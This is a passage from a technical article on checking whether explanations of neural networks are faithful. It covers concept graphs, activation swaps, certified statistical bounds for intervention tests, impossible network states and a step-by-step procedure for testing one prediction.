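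Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues applied the method to three language models and three tasks. To check a graph, they tried to predict each label from the concepts with arrows pointing directly to it. For Gemini 2 Flash on disease diagnosis, these concepts predicted the model's answer 67 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 61 per cent for other sets. On film reviews the figures were 80 and 77 per cent. The comparison favours the graph somewhat, because the other sets include very small ones. However, the graph's concepts ranked among the three best sets in most tests.

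The method requires all influence from the text to pass through the concepts, but Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues do not test this. The 67 per cent is a reason to doubt it, because if the concepts carried everything that determined the diagnosis, a good predictor given their values should come close to 100 per cent. The simple predictor or errors in the concept values could explain the gap, but so could a bypass like the one in the model of sheep pain.

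The concept values may well contain errors, because the same language model names the concepts, edits the texts and decides whether its edits worked. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend checks by people or other models. Also, for the first two tasks, a single graph covers all the texts, so an arrow from headache to the diagnosis doesn't establish that a headache influenced a particular patient's diagnosis.

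### How many swaps are enough

A researcher who tries 50 swaps and reports 48 successes may have been lucky, or may have stopped when the results looked good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers a statistical remedy. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, then samples from them at random. Each trial gets a score between 0 and 1, such as 0 if the network and its explanation agree and 1 if they disagree. The goal is to estimate the average score over all the inputs and interventions the claim covers.

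If the number of trials n is fixed in advance, the true average lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the observed average with probability at least 1 − δ. For 5,000 trials and 95 per cent confidence, this is 0.019. The formula no longer applies if the researcher looks at the results along the way and stops when they look good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, whose intervals all contain the true average at once with the stated probability, so the researcher may check after every trial. The simplest version widens the interval after 5,000 trials to 0.046. A second version, based on a betting argument, gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little and needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials in the experiments.

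Asiaee also lets the researcher concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. Weighting each score then corrects for how often the researcher chose that kind of swap, so the estimate still describes the original population.

In the first experiment, Asiaee took a network that recognises handwritten digits and simplified its second hidden layer from 512 units to 256, 128 or 64, in four different ways. Each trial took two images and swapped a random selection of the remaining units between them, in both the full and the simplified network. When each unit had a 50 per cent chance of being swapped, the best simplified network agreed with the full one only 69 per cent of the time, and none could be certified at 90 per cent. When the chance was 10 per cent, several could be. The best agreed 99 per cent of the time, and 64 trials were enough to certify it. A claim that an explanation is 90 per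 cent faithful is therefore incomplete without a description of the swaps.

The second experiment tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small on choosing the right name to complete a sentence. Asiaee altered the prompt, copied in the circuit's activations from the original prompt, and measured how much of the original preference for the right name came back. Each circuit recovered 96 or 97 per cent on average. The betting method certified the largest circuit at 95 per cent in 357 trials. The smallest did nearly as well, so a high certified score doesn't identify one circuit as the mechanism.

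Asiaee states that the guarantee covers the estimate, not whether the explanation captures the right causal structure. In repeated simulations, the betting intervals contained the true value between 93 and 100 per cent of the time. Asiaee describes this as at or above the stated level, but 93 per cent is below it if the stated level was 95 per cent, as it was in the main experiments.

### States that no input produces

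Abraham and colleagues warn that interventions can create implausible texts or network states unless researchers control them carefully. A swapped value is safer than an arbitrary number or the zeros that many removal tests use, because the network has produced it for at least one real input. But it may not fit the values around it.

This happened in the second swap above. Unit h1 kept its value of 1.0, which requires both "pasta" and "superb", while the swap set h2 to 0, which requires "superb" to be absent. No review produces both values. This causes no problem in the small network, because each unit has the same effect whatever the others do. In a nonlinear network, an impossible combination could cause behaviour that never occurs in normal use.

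One safeguard is to swap all the affected units together. Taking both h1 and h2 from "pasta waiter rude" sets them to 0.5 and 0 and lowers the logit to −0.75, the same value that deleting "superb" from the review gives. However, this swap can't separate the roles of h1 and h2. If two units always vary together on real inputs, researchers can only tell them apart by changing one without the other. They can run both kinds of swap and treat a result that appears only in the impossible state with more suspicion.

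### Edits that change more than one concept

Goyal and colleagues' definition assumes that an intervention can change one concept without changing the others. They note that this may fail when concepts exclude one another. Even when such an intervention is possible, an actual edit may have side effects. CEBaB's workers often had to rewrite much of a review to change one aspect, which may also have changed its tone or length. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues deliberately tolerate one or two unintended changes.

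As in the leakage test with rewritten reviews, readers' labels for all the concepts help to distinguish a faulty edit from a network that links two concepts. But the labels can't reveal changes to properties nobody thought to label. Having several people make the same change in different words is a partial check, because their edits are unlikely to share the same side effect.

### Maps that fit too easily

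Philosophers have long noted that almost any physical system can count as carrying out almost any computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states in any way. Geiger and colleagues discuss these "triviality arguments" and point out that lax rules for maps may also lead researchers to attribute too many representations to a network. Causal abstraction is stricter than matching states alone, because the map must also predict the results of interventions. But a sufficiently flexible map may still succeed for the wrong reasons, which is why the 159 placements in the XOR network could all pass.

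Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers between 1 and 10 and compared several explanations of how it did this. One was only that a layer contains whatever determines the total and that the network then outputs the total. This explanation passed every swap at all 12 layers, although it doesn't describe the steps of the addition. Explanations that did describe steps, such as "the network adds the first two numbers first", were only partly accurate in the middle layers.

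The search for a map can make the problem worse. Pîslar and colleagues use training to choose which coordinates to swap, and the training rewards coordinates whose swaps have the effects the explanation predicts. Testing the chosen coordinates on new inputs guards against overfitting. Repeating the search on a network with random weights, as Lepori and colleagues did for masks, would show how much success the search can produce by itself.

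A bottleneck model largely avoids this difficulty. Its Food and Service scores are already variables in the network, so nobody has to search for a map from activations to concepts. Whether the scores actually measure food and service is a question of semantic consistency. For concepts found after training, the map is part of the explanation, so a report should describe how flexible the map was.

### From an average to one prediction

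Pîslar and colleagues ask how to interpret an explanation for which 70 per cent of the swaps succeed. It might be nearly right for every input, or perfectly right for most and entirely wrong for the rest. A user who wants to understand one prediction needs to know which.

They solve this by letting different explanations cover different inputs. They record the result of swapping values between every pair of inputs, then look for the largest group of inputs within which one explanation reaches a chosen level of accuracy. They repeat this search on the remaining inputs with the other explanations. Any input left over gets the empty explanation, which always passes. The share of inputs that get a non-empty explanation measures the strength of the combined explanation.

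On a task that involves evaluating short Boolean expressions, single explanations covered at most about half of the 64 inputs with perfect accuracy. One pair of explanations together covered 75 per cent, and another pair covered 88 per cent. When Pîslar and colleagues lowered the required accuracy to 80 per cent, every explanation covered all the inputs, so coverage no longer distinguished them. It is possible to test every pair of inputs when there are only 64, but not with restaurant reviews, so an explanation that worked for a group of reviews would need testing on new swaps.

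Another approach is to estimate the effects for each input and report the uncertainty. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) does this to test the reasons that language models give for their answers. It edits a question to remove or replace a concept and estimates how much the concept affected the answer to that question, with a 90 per cent credible interval. It then compares this estimate with the effect implied by the model's stated reasons.

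### A procedure for one prediction

These tests fit together as a check on a single path. Before running anything, the person testing the path should write down its predictions, because an explanation in words is easy to reinterpret once the results are known. The output, the baseline and the allowed error should also be the same for every step. The test then has three steps:

1. Edit the tokens. Delete or replace the words that the path names, and record the changes in the units, the concepts and the label.
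2. Swap the subnetwork's activations. Take values from source reviews that differ in the relevant concept, and record the changes in the concepts and the label.
3. Set the concept. Overwrite its score and record the change in the label.

After each step, the test compares the predicted and observed values at every level above the change. The following table shows this comparison for an account of the four-word review that omits the link from h2 to Service but is otherwise correct. Each cell gives the predicted value, then the observed value.

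| Intervention | Food | Service | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "superb" | 0.5 / 0.5 | −2.0 / −2.5 | −0.5 / −0.75 |
| Replace h2 with 0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | −2.0 / −2.5 | 0.0 / −0.25 |
| Replace h3 with 0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 2.25 / 2.25 |
| Set Service to 0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 0 / 0 | 2.0 / 2.0 |

The first row shows that "superb" affects Service, but not which unit is responsible. The second row shows that it is h2. The last row rules out an error in the link from Service to the logit, so the wrong logits in the first two rows must come from the wrong Service scores. Setting only the concept would not have revealed any error.

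The steps differ in how much they can reveal about a particular model. In SparseCBM, the label score is a weighted sum of the concepts, so the effect of setting a concept is known in advance. The effect of replacing everything that one concept's subnetwork computes at a given layer is also known in advance, because the concept takes the value it had for the source review. The informative tests are edits to the tokens and swaps of selected parts within a subnetwork. Unlike SparseCBM's correction method, none of them changes the masks or weights.

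The path's predictions will rarely be exact in a real network, so the results need a comparison. Editing words that the path treats as irrelevant and swapping the same number of randomly chosen units show how much the scores change anyway. Using many source reviews prevents one unusual source from deciding the result. Asiaee's statistics can apply to a single prediction if the base review stays fixed and only the sources and swapped units vary. If the number of swaps is fixed in advance, 738 swaps are enough to estimate the success rate for that review to within 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence.
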